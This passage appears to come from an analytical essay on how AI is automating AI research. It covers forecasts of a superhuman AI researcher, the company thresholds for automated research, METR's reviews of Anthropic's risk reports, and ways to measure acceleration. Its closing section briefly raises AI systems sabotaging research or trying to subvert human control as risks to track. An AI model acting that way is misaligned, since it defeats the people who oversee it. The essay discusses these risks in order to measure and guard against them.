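| $100,000 | $550,000 | $5 million |

At $1,000 a test, the company does slightly better without the researcher, even though the researcher's judgement is ten times as good. At $100,000 a test, it would be foolish to do without the researcher. If this is roughly how companies decide, they will rely on human judgement longest where experiments must be large and where computing power is scarce. Automatic testing of many small changes can still replace a job if it finds enough improvements, even if it is, as Narayanan dismissively calls it, "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning a mechanical hunt for better settings.

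Reorganisation can also stall when AI improves only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency. Even a perfect AI can only double its speed, so further gains have to come from elsewhere. They expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until it reaches a part of the process that AI does not help with. A company that cut its staff during a spurt might later find that it needed them.

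### Slow diffusion or full automation in 2027

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, but gradually. They call this view "AI as normal technology", and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* compares it with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. In the keynote, Narayanan supports the prediction of gradual change with tests in which AI agents became much more accurate over about two years while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that gets 70% of tasks right is useful if it always succeeds on the same ones, but not if it may fail at any task without warning.

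Narayanan also cites bank tellers and radiologists as workers whose numbers grew despite automation, but teller jobs have since declined and radiologists still read nearly every scan. The argument about reliability is stronger, but it applies more to a hospital or a bank than to a laboratory, where researchers can rerun a failed experiment.

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027, expects a much faster change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be capable of automating all white-collar work.

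Their main reason is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they take to mean that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They then extrapolate several trends.

| Method | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" at the same pace | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in how much staff say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
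| Continue the rise in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Continue the rise in how much each point of model improvement speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement among the dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic's staff report, and a mistake in either would shift several dates at once. The forecast has also moved quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had barely changed. They acknowledge that even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they now believe had happened by November. A model that gave such low odds to that speed-up is a doubtful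 guide to the following year. They call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary.

Others who take the same evidence seriously are less confident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic predicted a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is abruptly changing research jobs but argues that self-improvement will not lead to a sudden takeoff.

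The two camps disagree less about laboratories than one would think from their headlines. Narayanan grants that a company could build an AI that builds its own successor, but denies that this would immediately put people out of work. The AI Futures Project predicts what AI will be able to do, not how many people companies will employ. It defines its milestone by comparing AI alone with people alone, so a company could reach it and still get better results from using both. Cunningham and colleagues similarly write that "automatability does not imply automation", since regulation or slow adoption could keep people employed in research that machines could do.

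Narayanan and the AI Futures Project do disagree about judgement. He thinks machines are a long way from human creativity, while the Project expects AI's research taste to surpass that of the best human researchers within about a year. Companies could test this by letting agents choose a random share of medium-sized experiments without human approval and comparing the results with those of experiments people chose.

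## What surviving jobs mean for thresholds on AI research

Some of the capability thresholds AI companies have set for AI research depend on whether AI could replace researchers, and others depend on how fast AI improves. If research jobs last as radiologists' jobs have, the replacement thresholds could be crossed years after the speed thresholds.

### How the companies word their thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated research. The first is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute" for all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, plausibly due in large part to automation.

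The doubling refers to the rate of progress, not to researchers' output. The policy's example starts from a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold scale-up. Doubling that rate means making two such years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that it clarified this in April because the February wording could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity.

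Anthropic's older policy set a lower bar for replacement. From March 2025 it had separate thresholds for fully automating entry-level AI research work and for dramatically accelerating progress. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. Replacing every researcher is much harder than replacing a newcomer, so the current replacement test would give a later warning than the old one.

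OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), both paraphrased in the table, also combine different kinds of measure.

| Company and date | What crosses the threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI can fully automate entry-level research work | Whole-role |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers | Whole-role |
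| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Acceleration |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("High") | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Closest to task-share |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("Critical") | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Whole-role or acceleration |
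| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has sped up progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Acceleration |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Whole-role |

None of these is a pure task-share threshold, though OpenAI's "High" level is similar because it measures how much AI helps researchers who stay in their jobs. Companies have also used tests of individual tasks as evidence. In 2024, for example, Anthropic assessed its models' autonomy against tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

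### The same definitions applied to radiology

Suppose health regulators had promised in 2016 to bring in stronger safeguards once software could do a radiologist's job. The date they had to act would have depended on how they defined the job.

| Trigger | When it would have applied | What was happening in hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Software beats specialists on a benchmark for the core task | 2017, with CheXNet | Radiologists read nearly every scan |
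| Output per radiologist doubles | Almost in the early 2000s, for CT in Vancouver | Digital images had replaced film, but radiologists still read them |
| Software can do the whole job with no radiologist | Not by December 2026 | Software assists with many scans, and Europe has approved it to clear some mammograms alone |

A regulator who treated a benchmark for reading X-rays as a measure of reading in general would have acted in 2017. That would have been a mistake, because CheXNet's result covered only pneumonia. A threshold based on the share of working hours that software could automate would have been more careful but not much clearer. If the threshold were half of working time, even perfect reading software would not meet it for the hospital radiologists who spent 36% of their time on images, but it would easily meet it for a radiologist who reads scans from home all day.

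The number of American radiologists rose both before and after 2017, when a program first beat radiologists on the benchmark. The whole-role condition is still unmet, so neither threshold corresponds to a change in staffing. Patients were also affected at other times. Around 2000, clinics that adopted computer-aided mammography performed more biopsies without finding more cancer. More recently, AI helped Swedish radiologists find 29% more cancers at screening with far fewer readings, while a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

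Based on the Vancouver figures, a rule that looked only at output would nearly have triggered when hospitals gave up film, although no machine had learned to read a scan. Anthropic's policy guards against this by requiring that automation plausibly explain much of the acceleration, but someone then has to work out what caused it.

A threshold that triggers somewhat too early is also easier to defend for AI research than for radiology, because acting early does less harm. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, patients would have waited longer for their results. An AI company that acts a year early spends money on security and perhaps loses ground to competitors, but if it waits a year too long, it may already have built something dangerous.

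### A laboratory of 100 researchers

A hypothetical laboratory has 100 researchers who each work 40 hours a week. AI automates the tasks that fill 80% of that time, at negligible cost, and people keep the rest, such as choosing projects and judging results. Research that used to take someone a week now takes eight hours of their time. The laboratory has plenty of ideas waiting, so it keeps everyone, and its researchers spend all their time on what used to be a fifth of the job. By Amdahl's law, research can run up to five times as fast if labour is all that limits it.

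A whole-role threshold would not trigger, because the laboratory cannot do without its 100 people. A task-share threshold set anywhere up to 80% would.

The laboratory could instead have used the same AI to do the same amount of research with fewer people, keeping 20 and dismissing 80. Research would be no faster, and AI still could not replace the remaining 20, so neither an acceleration threshold nor a whole-role threshold would be met. Headcount is therefore a poor guide to whether AI is speeding up research.

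The fivefold gain also depends on computing power never limiting research. The table shows how much faster research gets if the laboratory's labour becomes worth five times as much but it has no more chips for experiments than before. The formulas are the same as in the discussion of experiments and computing power. Labour and computing power have equal weight in every row except the one that uses Greenblatt's equation. The last column follows the example in Anthropic's policy, where half of progress comes from growth in computing power for training, and assumes that AI does not speed up that growth.

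| How easily labour replaces computing power for experiments | Speed of research | Speed of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power sets no limit | 5 times | 3 times |
| Greenblatt's equation (elasticity of 1) | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Elasticity of 0.83 | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Elasticity of 0 | No change | No change |

With any of these limits on computing power, a laboratory whose researchers have become five times as productive would fall short of Anthropic's doubling. Under Greenblatt's equation, researchers would have to be about 7.4 times as productive to double the pace of overall progress, so AI would have to take over about 86% of their time instead of 80%. If the laboratory instead doubled its computing power for experiments, overall progress would be about 2.2 times as fast, but it would be harder to say how much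 of the increase came from automation.

The gain would be smaller still if the AI agents ran on some of the chips meant for experiments. If they used a fifth of that computing power, research under Greenblatt's equation would be 2.2 times as fast instead of 2.4.

An acceleration threshold is working as intended if it does not trigger when scarce chips keep research from speeding up, since much of the danger comes from new capabilities arriving too quickly. A whole-role threshold gives the same result whether research is five times as fast or no faster.

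### METR's objection to the February risk report

METR had already criticised Anthropic for reasoning that would miss a laboratory like this one. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because it could not easily replace even entry-level researchers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, agreed that the risk was very low but considered the evidence inadequate. METR objected that AI could speed up progress dramatically without fully automating research, for example if it did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only set the overall direction.

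The review also showed that it is hard to test whether AI can replace someone. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that replacement was unlikely, even though a 40% chance is too high to rule it out.

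Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic had counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. METR worried that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the results, but it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. Employees also knew from the survey's title and wording that its purpose was to help rule out a higher safety level.

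METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. METR's review was not fully independent, because Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it neither blocked nor redacted the review.

### A factor of 1.97

By August the argument had moved from replacing researchers to the pace of progress. In the public version of its next risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

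In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private report and thought the public version understated the speed-up. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

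The figures 1.97 and 2 differ by 1.5%, far less than the uncertainty in any published estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic could truthfully tell the public that the figure was below two, but according to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Such disputes would be less likely if a company published its estimate with a margin of error instead of only reporting whether it was above or below the threshold.

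### Anthropic's November statement

Anthropic announced in documents for a planned public share sale that it had crossed the threshold. Zinner compared three versions of the documents. On October 26, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, it said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

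The day before, Anthropic had written that it was uncertain but did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy lets the company count a doubling it expects but has not yet seen. Under the whole-role test alone, Anthropic would have had nothing to announce, since Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing the whole research staff.

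According to Mowshowitz, Cotra had read the evidence as stronger than that, concluding from METR's findings and the policy's wording that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

A company that waits for benchmark scores to show faster progress may adopt safeguards too late, because the scores show it only after the research behind them is finished. Acting on expectations can avoid this delay, but outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had METR omit material from the published assessment, including its forecasts for future models.

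The policy links several plans to this threshold. Anthropic intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, including security that can stop the best-resourced attackers, but does not commit to following these recommendations on its own. Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop research, but Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

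Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic has said that it met the threshold but has not identified any model that crosses it. Read literally, the policy might not require the review yet, although Anthropic's plans for this threshold include external review anyway.

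### The case for whole-role wording

Whole-role thresholds have advantages. People at the company know a researcher's job well, so asking whether a system could replace a new colleague is more concrete than asking how fast capabilities are improving. They don't have to divide the job into tasks or estimate how quickly AI would have improved without AI's help. Better benchmark scores alone are not enough to cross the threshold, so a whole-role threshold would have prevented a false alarm about radiologists in 2017.

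Full replacement also changes what limits the growth of research. As long as every project needs some human time, the number of human researchers limits how many projects a company can run. In the laboratory of 100, AI cannot raise output above five times the old level without taking over more of the job. Once no person is needed, the company can add researchers by running more copies of the AI, and is limited instead by computing power and money.

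These arguments support using full replacement as a sign that the most serious safeguards are overdue, but not as the first warning. If AI took over 90% of researchers' time instead of 80%, the maximum speed-up would rise from fivefold to tenfold without anyone being replaced. The wording is also less concrete than it sounds, since Anthropic ended up asking 16 people for their opinions. An entry-level threshold gives an earlier warning than one for all staff, but it can still miss a large speed-up if newcomers keep even one task that AI cannot do.

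### Problems with measuring acceleration

Acceleration thresholds measure something closer to the danger, but they need a baseline. Under Anthropic's policy, progress meets the threshold only if it is twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index, and 13 a year during their best three generations. If they now gain 20, that is twice the usual rate but only about 1.5 times the best rate. They would have to gain 26 points a year to meet both conditions.

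The baseline will probably become harder to estimate as AI does more of the research. Nobody can observe how fast today's laboratories would progress without AI, and the last period when they worked without it will be longer ago. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up already depends heavily on whether it includes other developers' models, and METR's view of how much AI contributed is largely a guess.

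Outsiders also depend on the company for nearly all the data, and even METR could not publish most of its best evidence. A company has reasons to keep this data from competitors and may also prefer not to announce that it has crossed a threshold. An independent reviewer with full access can reduce this problem, but readers still have to trust the reviewer's conclusions.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking several measures together because none is reliable alone, including the number of researchers, how they spend their time, how companies divide their computing power, and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than people. In the laboratory of 100, headcount would be unchanged, but time records would show that people had stopped doing four-fifths of their old work.

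Chan and colleagues also address the risk of weaker human oversight, which neither job losses nor faster progress would reveal. In that laboratory, each piece of research gets eight hours of human attention instead of 40, so people have fewer chances to notice a mistake or sabotage by an AI system. But AI could also improve oversight, they point out, because agents leave detailed logs and other AI systems can check their work. To find out which effect is stronger, they suggest that companies record how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, how many of its errors get past human reviewers, and how often it tries to subvert human control. They recommend that governments develop confidential ways for companies to report some of this, perhaps publishing only industry totals, so that companies don't have to reveal their research methods to competitors.
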